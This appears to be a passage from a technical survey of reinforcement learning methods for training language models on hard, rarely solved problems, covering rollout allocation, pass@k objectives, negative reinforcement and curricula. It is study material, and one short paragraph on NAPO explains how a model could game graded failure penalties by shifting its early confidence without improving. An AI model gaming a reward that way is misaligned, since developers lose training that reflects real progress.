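Xu and Ding's method, SPO, samples one rollout per problem instead of a group and compares its reward with a running estimate of the model's success rate on that problem. The first estimate comes from eight rollouts before training starts. Each later result updates it, and older results count for less, especially if the model has changed a lot since. If the estimate is 10%, a success gets an advantage of +0.9 and a failure gets −0.1. SPO then rescales these advantages across a batch of 2,048 rollouts. A rollout can therefore contribute to training even if other attempts at the problem would have had the same result. In Xu and Ding's GRPO comparison run, the share of rollouts in zero-advantage groups rose from about 60% to over 80%.

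This doesn't help with a problem the model has never solved, because the estimate is then 0 and the next failure has an advantage of 0 before rescaling. If the estimate is slightly above 0, a failure pushes the model a little away from what it just tried, but the model still needs 1/p rollouts on average to find a success.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with SPO and with GRPO, and tested it on five sets of competition problems. When they took the most common of 32 answers, SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The average accuracy of a single answer was almost the same, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. They didn't compare SPO with dynamic sampling.

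The SPO paper also reports that SPO collected training data 4.35 times as fast as GRPO in a simulation where some rollouts took much longer than others. Both methods started 48 rollouts and needed 24. GRPO had to wait 486 seconds for three complete groups, while SPO used the first 24 rollouts to finish, which took 112 seconds. If hard problems require longer attempts, taking the first rollouts to finish would tend to discard the ones a developer most wants to keep.

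### When a discarded problem can return

With groups of 16, dynamic sampling keeps nearly every group from a problem the model solves half the time, but only 15% of the groups from a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which gives hard problems more rollouts instead, argues that this biases training towards problems of middling difficulty. It does, but GRPO has the same bias without the filter, because groups whose attempts all score the same don't contribute to the update anyway. Dynamic sampling mainly puts more contributing groups into each update, with the same mix of difficulties. However, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calculates that on hard problems, dynamic sampling increases the average penalty for a failure much more than the average reward for a success.

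As the model improves, some problems drop out of the mixture because the model now always solves them, and others enter because it has started to solve them occasionally. Problems can enter later because DAPO discards a group only for the current step and leaves the problem in the collection. With 17,000 problems and at least 512 per step, each problem comes up again within about 33 steps, and a single success among the 16 new rollouts is enough to include it. A problem whose success rate stays at 1% is included about once in seven passes through the collection, and one that stays at 0.1% about once in 63.

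A filter that acts before sampling can be stricter. DEPO's range excludes problems with a 10% success rate, although 57% of groups of eight attempts at such a problem would have mixed results. After the first 100 steps, BERT also receives results only for the problems it lets through, so if it underestimates the model's chances on an excluded problem, it can correct the error only by learning from similar problems. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can remove useful problems, and accuracy fell when they made the filter too aggressive.

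SPO chooses problems at random, weighting each by √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is its estimated success rate. It draws a problem the model has never solved about one eleventh as often as one it solves half the time. The added 0.05 ensures that every problem can still be drawn, and once the model solves a problem for the first time, SPO draws it several times as often.

The Sudoku curriculum postpones whole difficulty levels instead of single puzzles. It regularly tests the model on a sample of puzzles from each level, which adds 4–8% to the training time, and then trains on the level with the highest accuracy between 30% and 80%. If no level falls in that range and some are still too hard, the model goes back to the last level it practised. The model therefore can't train on a puzzle it solves once in ten attempts until its accuracy on the whole level reaches 30%, even though a group of eight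 attempts at that puzzle would often contain a success.

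## Sampling more attempts on hard problems

A developer can keep sampling a problem after 8 or 16 failures instead of discarding it. At a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p rollouts on average, though the number varies a lot. At p = 1%, the average is 100 rollouts, but 100 rollouts have only a 63% chance of including a success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 rollouts.

Sampling every problem 300 times would use most of the rollouts on problems the model already solves. Most methods of this kind therefore keep the total number of rollouts roughly fixed and move them from some problems to others.

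### Dividing 1,000 rollouts among ten problems

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rollouts for ten problems whose success rates range from 50% down to zero. An even split gives each problem 100. An adaptive rule could sample each problem until the first success and give up after 350 failures, which takes an average of 998 rollouts in total. The last column shows a third division, which minimizes noise in the update.

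| Success rate p | Even split: chance of a success | Until success or 350: average rollouts | Until success or 350: chance of a success | Least noise: rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | >99% | 2 | >99% | 224 |
| 30% | >99% | 3 | >99% | 205 |
| 20% | >99% | 5 | >99% | 179 |
| 10% | >99% | 10 | >99% | 135 |
| 5% | 99% | 20 | >99% | 98 |
| 2% | 87% | 50 | >99% | 63 |
| 1% | 63% | 97 | 97% | 45 |
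| 0.5% | 39% | 165 | 83% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 295 | 30% | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 350 | 0 | 3 |

The even split finds a success on 7.0 of the ten problems on average, and the adaptive rule on 8.1. The adaptive rule does better because it uses only 40 rollouts on the five easiest problems, while the even split uses 500. But it also uses 350 rollouts, more than a third of the total, on a problem the model cannot solve. The developer can't avoid this without knowing p, because on the problem with a 0.1% success rate, the model also fails all 350 attempts 70% of the time.

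### Finding a success or reducing noise

A developer may want extra rollouts for a different reason. Two samples of rollouts from the same model give two different updates, and the variance measures how widely such updates scatter. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate this variance for RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. For one problem with n rollouts, it is proportional to

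p(1 − p) / (n − 1).

The calculation assumes that the length of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to whether the rollout is correct. To minimize the sum over all problems, the developer should move rollouts between problems until one more rollout would reduce the sum by the same amount whichever problem it went to. That happens when p(1 − p)/(n − 1)² is the same for every problem, so n − 1 should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

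The last column of the table follows this rule, with the minimum of three rollouts per problem that Nguyen and colleagues require. The problem the model solves half the time gets 224 rollouts, and the one it solves once in a thousand attempts gets 15. With this division, the model solves only 6.2 problems at least once, fewer than with the even split.

When the model almost never solves a problem, the gradient estimate for that problem has low variance because nearly every group of rollouts gives an update of zero. Allocating rollouts to reduce variance makes sense for problems that already produce both successes and failures, but it takes rollouts away from the problems that need the most of them to produce a first success.

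### Sampling again until something succeeds

GDEPO, the method that Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, use to train a theorem prover, pursues the first success directly. The model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step. For each problem, training runs as follows:

1. The model writes a group of proofs, and Lean checks them.
2. If none is valid, the system samples a new group for the same problem, up to a limit such as three rounds.
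3. The system updates the model on the last group it sampled.
4. If the first valid proof came in a later round, the system repeats the update several times.

With groups of eight, sampling three rounds instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 21% when the success rate per attempt, p, is 1%, and from 0.8% to 2.4% when p is 0.1%. A cap of three rounds mainly helps with problems whose success rate is slightly too low for a single group.

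Yan and colleagues started from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which solves 25 of the 644 university competition problems in PutnamBench. They trained it on 30,000 problems, including 30% that a far larger prover had failed to solve in 32 attempts. With repeated sampling but without the extra updates, the model solved 36 PutnamBench problems, compared with 27 for ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward. On the easier MiniF2F benchmark, repeated sampling raised the pass rate only from 84.6% to 84.9%.

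This comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because repeated sampling generates extra rollouts. The GRPO run also used a training set with fewer hard problems. Yan and colleagues describe reward terms for short and unrepetitive proofs, which may have affected the repeated-sampling run. So the result suggests more attempts help on hard problems, but it doesn't show they are the best use of the same compute.

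AERO, the method from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the total number of rollouts fixed. In their experiments, GRPO samples 16 rollouts for every problem, while AERO starts with eight and puts the other eight into a shared pool. It then gives rollouts from the pool to problems without a success, two at a time, until every problem has a success or the pool is empty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 26.1% of problems ended with no success under AERO, compared with 33.6% under GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 17.8% and 24.4%.

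Saving about a quarter of the failed problems made little difference to accuracy in mathematics. The smaller model scored 34.5% with AERO and 34.0% with GRPO, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The larger model scored 48.0% with AERO and 46.9% with GRPO, a borderline result. In programming, AERO scored 26.4% and GRPO 23.8%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

AERO also roughly halves the total compute. The saving comes from updating the model on an average of 4.6 rollouts per problem instead of 16, not from generating less. To compare the methods at about the same compute, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO with only eight rollouts per problem. The smaller model scored 32.1% with this setup and 34.5% with AERO. The improvement can't be attributed to the reallocation alone, because AERO also discards some of the failures in other groups and gives a small negative weight to failures on problems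 that remain unsolved.

### Following predicted success rates

VIP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, applies the variance rule. Since p is unknown before sampling, VIP predicts it from recent results on the same problem and on problems with similar wording. It then divides the batch's attempts among the problems accordingly, with a minimum and a maximum for each. These two steps add about 1% to the training time.

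Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with two algorithms, using an average of eight or 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. With equal numbers of rollouts, average accuracy was higher with VIP in 19 of 24 comparisons and lower in three.

The runs were noisy, however. With an average of eight rollouts and no VIP, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 3.4% on AIME 2024 when trained with RLOO and 7.9% with Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, the advantages in these two algorithms differ only by a constant factor of 8/7, so the 4.5-point gap is probably due to chance. That gap is larger than most of the gains from VIP, so the number of comparisons in VIP's favour is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

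In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues came close to comparing the two goals directly. They replaced the variance rule with one they call "inverse accuracy", which, judging by its name, favours problems with low predicted success rates. On AIME 2024, the small model trained with RLOO scored 6.8% with this rule and 9.7% with VIP. The results are noisy, so this is only weak evidence for preferring problems of medium difficulty.

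*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) plans the rollout budget for the whole training run instead of one batch. Its method, CERO, assigns each problem a value that grows with its estimated p(1 − p) and shrinks as the problem receives more rollouts. CERO also sets a threshold that rises when training uses rollouts faster than the budget allows. Problems whose value exceeds the threshold get the maximum number of rollouts, and the rest get none.

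VIP and CERO both favour success rates near 50%, where p(1 − p) is highest. VIP uses p(1 − p) to measure noise that more rollouts would average out, whereas CERO uses it to measure how much a model can learn from the contrast between successes and failures.

A problem the model keeps failing therefore gets a smaller share of the budget. If CERO's estimate starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimated p(1 − p) is 0.167. It drops to 0.082 after eight real failures and to 0.015 after 64. *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method that can gradually give old results less weight, so that a neglected problem slowly regains priority. In the paper's experiments, each selected problem gets one group of eight attempts, and CERO decides which problems to select and how often.

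Zong and colleagues gave every method 256,000 rollouts. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, CERO beat GRPO by 2.6, 2.1 and 1.6 points on three models. On the same models, it beat Knapsack RL by 3.3, 0.7 and 0.1 points. Knapsack RL is an earlier method that divides each batch's budget according to the estimated value of sampling each problem. CERO outperformed GRPO while picking the hardest and easiest problems only about 0.65 times as often as random selection would. It picked problems 1.72 times as often as random selection when their predicted success rate was 40–60%.

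The evidence for varying the number of rollouts over time is weaker. CERO was never more than 1,920 rollouts ahead of an even schedule, less than 1% of the budget. Over three runs, it scored 1.1 points more than a version with a constant number of rollouts, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points for CERO and 0.7 for the constant version. Such a small change in timing seems unlikely to produce so large a gain, and chance may account for much of it.

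### Giving up early

A developer can also save rollouts by stopping before a group is complete. SARA, which Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets*, propose as a cheaper form of dynamic sampling, begins with two rollouts per problem and then adds one at a time. Once a problem has both a success and a failure, SARA can accept it, because further rollouts cannot make the group unanimous again. If the first n rollouts all fail, the estimated chance that a full group of k would have mixed results is

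(k − n) / (k + 1).

This formula assumes that all success rates were equally likely before sampling. For a group of eight, it gives 56% after three failures and 44% after four. The default threshold is 45%, so SARA drops the problem after the fourth failure and tries a new one. Stopping early makes hard problems easier to overlook. At p = 10%, the first four attempts all fail 66% of the time, while a full group of eight would all fail 43% of the time.

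Nomand and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 300 updates with each method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.5% | 150,000 |
| Prediction from earlier results (DPS) | 53.1% | 150,000 |
| SARA | 53.3% | 490,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 54.0% | 630,000 |
| SARA with DPS | 54.9% | 210,000 |

SARA used 22% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling but more than three times as many as GRPO. Choosing problems by their earlier results was almost as accurate as SARA and used less than a third as many rollouts. The experiments used small models on a single GPU, and Nomand and colleagues promise to release their code only on publication, so these figures need independent confirmation.

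### What a rare success is worth

If a model's success rate on a problem, p, is zero, sampling more rollouts will never produce a success. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but a success rate of one in a billion is no better in practice. Even a group of 512 rollouts contains a success only 40% of the time at p = 0.1% and 5% of the time at p = 0.01%. A longer search also increases the risk that an apparent success is a verifier error.

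Very large groups are also an inefficient way to get mixed results on an ordinary collection of problems. On Big-Math, groups of 64 are unanimous less than half as often as groups of eight, but each uses eight times as many rollouts, so the same number of rollouts yields less than a fifth as many mixed groups.

When a rare success does turn up in a large group, the failures around it dilute its effect. In Bay and Yearick's identity, σ scales the difference Δ between correct and incorrect rollouts. With one success in n rollouts, σ is √(n − 1)/n:

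| Group | σ (with division by the standard deviation) | σ² (without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 success in 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 success in 64 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 1 success in 512 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

If Δ has the same length in both cases, a group with one success in 512 rollouts moves the model about 9% as far as an evenly split group with division by σ, and less than 1% as far without it. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the update that contains the same σ². They keep only one success and one failure from each problem that AERO rescues. This raises σ back to 0.5, but the comparison uses only two rollouts, and the success may have been a lucky guess.

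GDEPO's repeated updates offer a rough test of whether one update makes full use of a late success. When Yan and colleagues added them to repeated sampling, the model solved 41 PutnamBench problems instead of 36, which suggests that one update is not enough. The evidence is indirect because PutnamBench consists of new problems, so it doesn't measure how much more often the model solves the problem it was trained on.

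Even if the model improves a lot after each success, a problem may stay hard for a long time. Suppose the model starts at p = 0.1% and every success doubles its success rate on that problem, with no other updates undoing the gain. After the first success, p is 0.2%, and the next group of eight rollouts still has a 98% chance of containing no successes. Reaching about 13% takes seven successes, which require nearly 2,000 rollouts on average, half of them before the first success.

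## Rewarding at least one success, and learning from failures

When extra sampling finds a success on a hard problem, that success has little effect on training because it is surrounded by failures. A developer can increase its effect by training the model to solve each problem at least once in k attempts, instead of as often as possible. Other methods directly increase the weight of rare successes or try to learn from the failures.

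### How pass@k weights each problem

Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k − 1) · ∇p.

With k = 1, every problem has a weight of 1, so the objective is the ordinary one. With k = 8, the weight is about 7.5 for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. The model has little left to gain on the easier problem, because eight attempts at it already include a success 99.6% of the time. Problems with a success rate below about 26% get more weight than under the ordinary objective, and the rest get less.

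But ∇p tends to shrink on hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simple model, where the slope of the success rate is p(1 − p), the two effects combine as follows:

| Success rate p | Weight for k = 8 | Slope (the update for k = 1) | Update for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.250 | 0.016 |

The update is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1 and 11% for k = 8. A larger k moves this peak towards harder problems, but the update still vanishes as p approaches zero. Like the arcsine objective behind GRPO, pass@k increases with p and treats all failures on a problem alike, so it isn't reward shaping.

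### From a group of rollouts to an update

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, build the update from a standard estimate of pass@k. Suppose that c of n rollouts are correct, where n is at least k, and write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of k rollouts, C(n − c, k) contain no success. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

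ρ(n, c, k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals pass@k on average. With 16 rollouts, one success and k = 8, half of the possible sets of 8 contain the success, so the estimate is 0.5.

In the update, each rollout gets credit for every set that contains it and has at least one correct member. A correct rollout gets a weight of k/n. An incorrect one gets (k/n) · ρ(n − 1, c, k − 1), because at least one of the other k − 1 members must be correct. In the example, the success gets 0.5 and each failure gets 0.23.

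Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that this update makes some incorrect rollouts more likely. The update still increases pass@k on average, because equal weights on all rollouts cancel out and only the difference between 0.5 and 0.23 matters. In any single group, though, the positive weights on failures add noise.

If c = 0, no set contains a success, so ρ(n − 1, 0, k − 1) is zero and every rollout gets a weight of zero. Training for pass@k makes the first success more valuable, but a group with no successes still produces no update.

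*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise with a different comparison. Max@K extends pass@k to graded rewards by taking the best reward among k attempts. Each rollout's advantage is the average best reward over all sets of k rollouts that contain it, minus the average over all sets that don't. With eight rollouts, one success and k = 4, the success gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure gets 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. The advantages always sum to zero, and they are all zero when every rollout fails.

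When Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, this cut the variance of the gradient by 77% on average compared with one of Walder and Karkhanis's estimators. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 2.4% higher for that model and 5.2% higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Results on ordinary training problems

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with different values of k and tested them on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

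| Model | Trained for | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 1 | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | k = 8 | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 1 | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | k = 8 | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training for k = 8 raised the score by five or six points with 16 attempts and lowered it by about two with a single attempt. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k during training can improve both scores.

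Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, found no such loss. They give each set of k rollouts the highest reward in the set, compute GRPO-style advantages for the sets, and use these to compute advantages for the individual rollouts. With eight rollouts and k = 4, a problem stops contributing to training once five rollouts succeed, because every set of four then contains a success.

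In their experiments, ordinary training improved pass@1 at first and then stalled, while pass@k barely changed. Training for pass@k kept raising pass@k and improved pass@1 somewhat. With further training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary training settles too early on whatever already works, and that tolerating some failures keeps the model trying alternatives.

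### Results on problems the model almost never solves

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result on hard problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Walder and Karkhanis's estimator on problems it had failed 128 times in a row. With higher values of k, the model solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts and earned a lower average reward. The lower average reward is unsurprising, since training for pass@k sacrifices some reliability by design. But training with k = 8 should improve the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

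Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that pass@k depends only on p, so if p is zero and progress on other problems doesn't carry over, no value of k can help. This explains why performance didn't improve, but not why a larger k made it worse. The second is that when a success occurs, the estimator gives part of the credit to the failures, which narrows the gap between the success and the failures and slows learning.

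Whether the gap narrows depends on k and on the size of the group. For one success in a group of eight, Walder and Karkhanis's formula gives these weights:

| k | Success | Each failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At k = 4, the failures get a larger share of the credit, but the lone success still stands out more than at k = 1. At k = 8, the only possible set contains all eight rollouts, so all get the same weight. Qu and colleagues treat these weights as rewards in a standard algorithm that subtracts the group's mean, which reduces equal weights to zero. Their main training runs used eight rollouts per problem. If they also used eight in the k = 8 run, no group could have produced an update, and the poor result would be due more to the group size than to the objective. The second explanation is more convincing when k is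 close to the group size or when a group has several successes.

Walder and Karkhanis claim that training for pass@k enables learning on difficult tasks where ordinary training stalls. This is compatible with Qu and colleagues' result if the model sometimes succeeded at those tasks. With k = 8, the objective favours problems the model solves about once in nine attempts, which are much easier than problems it fails 128 times in a row.

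### Doubling the weight of rare successes

DA3PO, the method in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, is simpler. It follows DAPO but doubles the advantage of every correct rollout in a group where fewer than half are correct. In a group of 16, this raises the advantage of a lone success from 3.9 to 7.7.

The paper presents this as a correction for dynamic sampling, which raises the average penalty for a failure on hard problems (by a factor of 1.92 with groups of eight and a success rate of 10%). The average rises only because dynamic sampling drops all-failed groups, where every penalty is zero. The advantages in the remaining groups don't change, so there is no imbalance within a group to correct.

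Doubling the successes instead strengthens the average update most on problems the model rarely solves, which may still be useful. In a large group, successes account for a share 1 − p of the average update and failures for a share p, so doubling the successes multiplies the update by 2 − p. DA3PO therefore trains problems below a 50% success rate between 1.5 and 2 times as strongly as DAPO does, a mild version of the reweighting in pass@k.

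The reported gains are large for such a small change. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Average pass@k rose by about six points on both models, so the models became more accurate without losing variety. Multiplying by 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 2 also beat DAPO, though by less.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The developers reported the best checkpoint of each run, used AIME 2024 for both validation and testing, and compared the multipliers on the same benchmarks they report. DA3PO also doubles the weight of lucky guesses and of answers that match a wrong reference. It keeps dynamic sampling, so the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

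### Learning from failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the learning comes from failures. They split the update into positive reinforcement, which makes correct rollouts more likely, and negative reinforcement, which makes incorrect ones less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, using only the successes in some runs and only the failures in others.

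Training on failures alone worked about as well as GRPO. On the MATH test set, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% with failures alone and 93.9% with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 after training on failures alone was comparable to or better than before training. Training on successes alone improved that model's pass@1 but lowered its pass@k below its starting level for k above 8.

This happens because the two kinds of update redistribute probability differently. Making one token more likely takes probability away from all the others, including those that begin other correct solutions. Making a token less likely gives its probability to the others, and those that were already likely gain most. Suppose the model picks a wrong token with a probability of 60%, and the alternatives have 30%, 9% and 1%. The penalty pushes up the logit (the raw score behind the probability) of the 30% token 30 times as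 strongly as that of the 1% token. This helps if the right step is among the model's next most likely choices, but hardly at all if its probability is very low. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative reinforcement refines the model's existing knowledge and doesn't introduce new behaviour.

They also propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which learns from both kinds of rollout but gives failures more weight than successes. It improved pass@k on three benchmarks. However, Qwen3-4B could solve most MATH problems by the end of training, so many of its failures were probably on problems it could solve. It is less clear what a model can learn from failures on a problem it has never solved.

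### What a failure reveals when nothing has succeeded

A failure on a hard problem carries little information. Information theory measures the information in an event of probability q as −log₂ q bits. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure carries 0.015. A group of eight failures carries 0.12 bits, less than a fiftieth of the information in one success.

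A developer can still get an update from an all-failed group by giving every rollout in it the same penalty. The average update is then proportional to the gradient of pass@G, so on average the penalty has the same effect as rewarding groups with at least one success. It also has the same limitation, because when p is zero, ∇p is zero too. Each group of failures still moves the model, but these movements cancel out on average and add only noise.

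Learning more than this requires telling failures apart by something other than the outcome reward. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a second model to write wrong solutions that look right, and judges their quality partly with a reward model. These solutions mostly contain subtle errors of knowledge instead of obvious gaps in logic. Training on them beat the alternatives across three models and seven benchmarks, while simpler ways of using failures often did worse than reinforcement learning alone. Getting this extra information required a learned judge, which developers use verifiers to avoid.

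### Grading failures by their uncertainty

NAPO, the method in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, distinguishes between failed rollouts using the model's probabilities. For every token in a failed rollout, it calculates roughly how many alternatives the model was choosing between. It then divides the average over the first 20% of the rollout by the average over the whole rollout. A ratio above 1 means the model was more uncertain at the beginning than overall.

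When every rollout in a group fails, NAPO rescales these ratios to run from 0 to 1 and uses their negatives as advantages. The failure with the most early uncertainty gets −1 and the one with the least gets 0. If any rollout succeeds, NAPO uses the ordinary GRPO advantages. The extra calculation adds about 0.03% to training time.

The developers chose this score because the model's failed attempts showed more early uncertainty on problems it soon solved than on problems it kept failing. They also argue that a penalty has more effect where the model is uncertain, because a token it chooses with near certainty is hard to change.

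The observation doesn't quite support the method. It compares failures on different problems, whereas NAPO ranks failures on the same problem, and its rescaling removes any overall difference between problems. In a second test, the developers continued training twice from the same checkpoint with different random rollouts. The continuation with more early uncertainty gained a first success on 120 training problems, compared with 118 in the other. But it no longer solved 116 problems it had previously solved, compared with 103, so its net gain was smaller.

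The developers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's problems, of which it initially solved less than 20%:

| Method | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.6% | 73.3% | 3.1% | 40.0% |
| GRPO | 28.3% | 70.0% | 13.5% | 46.7% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 15.2% | 56.7% | 2.5% | 43.3% |
| NAPO | 29.9% | 80.0% | 12.2% | 53.3% |

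At pass@256, NAPO solved three more of the 30 problems than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025, while pass@1 hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were mixed, with a loss on AIME 2025. Weighted-REINFORCE did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which fits the idea that penalties work best when the model already has a good alternative. But the developers of a competing method ran this comparison, and they may not have found the best settings for Weighted-REINFORCE.

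Equal penalties did badly too. At pass@8 on AIME 2024, NAPO scored 27 points higher than a version that gave every rollout in an all-failed group a penalty of −0.1, but less than five points higher than GRPO, which ignores those groups. The −0.1 penalty seems to have been much worse than no penalty, and an equal penalty of −1 also fell far behind NAPO. The comparison with −0.1 used repeated tests of the same trained models, not new training runs. It also doesn't establish that early uncertainty is the right thing to measure. A test of that would assign NAPO's penalties at random within each group and check whether the benefit disappeared.

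Grading failures this way is reward shaping, because it favours some failures over others on the same problem. A model could reduce its penalty by starting more confidently, or by hesitating more later, without getting closer to the answer.

NAPO limits this risk in several ways. It doesn't use the grades in any group where a rollout succeeds, and it has no judge whose scores the model could learn to raise with convincing prose. Rescaling also normally gives at least one failure in the group the full penalty, so the model can't avoid it altogether. But on a problem the model never solves, the grades drive every update, and nothing corrects them if they push the model in the wrong direction. Penalizing all failures equally would avoid this danger, but it gave much worse results in NAPO's own tests.

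## Training on easier problems first or alongside

In a difficulty curriculum, the developer leaves the hard problems unchanged but chooses which problems the model trains on by how hard they are for it, hoping that practice on easier ones will make a first success on the harder ones more likely.

Staged ordering trains the model on easy problems first and moves to harder ones on a schedule. Fixed mixing keeps easy and hard problems in constant proportions throughout training. Adaptive selection, used by DEPO, CERO and the Sudoku curriculum, tracks the model's success rates and uses them to choose problems.

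Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. It then solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts, and in nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight fail. It solves a five-step problem of the same kind 17% of the time, so 77% of groups contain a success. If practice on the short problem raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the success rate on the long problem rises to 12% before the long problem has produced any updates. This works only if both problems use the same kind of step.

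### Graph search, where easier problems helped

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a puzzle whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model gets a list of the edges in a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a specified branch. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches of length ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path during training with Dr. GRPO. It could not even follow a random branch without mistakes, since that would give the correct path one time in ten.

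Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods that should work better when rewards are rare. One of them, VinePPO, has the model finish a solution several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. On the hard graphs no continuation succeeded, so every step got zero credit. Sampling more continuations didn't help.

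Rewarding Progress adds similar step scores to the outcome reward, but a separate model, the prover, writes the continuations. The standard prover is the starting model with four tries, and it also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh replaced it with two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. This made about 50% and 60% of the step scores non-zero, respectively, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model in training. Many of the scores may also have been noise. With three continuations per estimate and a prover that succeeds 65% of the time, a step that doesn't change the chance of success still gets a non-zero score about two thirds of the time.

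Best-of-N training rewards the model for succeeding at least once in N attempts, where N is eight here. Unlike Walder and Karkhanis's estimator, this version pushes the model away from its failed attempts even when every attempt fails. The weight on that push approaches N − 1 = 7 as the failure rate approaches 100%. Prakash and Buvanesh clipped the weights at 3, but the model still drifted into repeating characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped the drift, but the success rate stayed at zero.

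With each of these methods, including Dr. GRPO, the model learned to solve Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, where its initial success rate was about 20%. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the implementations themselves.

What worked was adding easier graphs and training with ordinary Dr. GRPO, but only some easier graphs helped:

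| Graphs mixed with Degree-10-Path-10 | Branches compared with the hard graphs | Length compared with the hard graphs | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-5-Path-5 | Half | Half | Yes |
| Degree-2-Path-5 | One fifth | Half | No |
| Degree-5-Path-2 | Half | One fifth | No |
| All three | – | – | Yes |

With Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, it learned to look up the destination in the list of edges, which requires no search or backtracking. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, the average for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

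The explanation for the two-branch graphs seems incomplete. Checking two of ten branches should find the right one a fifth of the time, so the model probably also failed to follow branches twice as long as those it was trained on.

The prover with 65% accuracy had trained only on the easier Degree-5-Path-5 graphs, while the one with 85% had trained on the equal mix. Training on easier graphs alone could therefore account for most of the improvement on the hard ones. Because it is hard to predict which problems will help, Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every available difficulty.

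### Competition mathematics, where they got in the way

Qu and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics. Their hard set contained 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They added easy problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time, and tested the results on the hard set and on two competitions, AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
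|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
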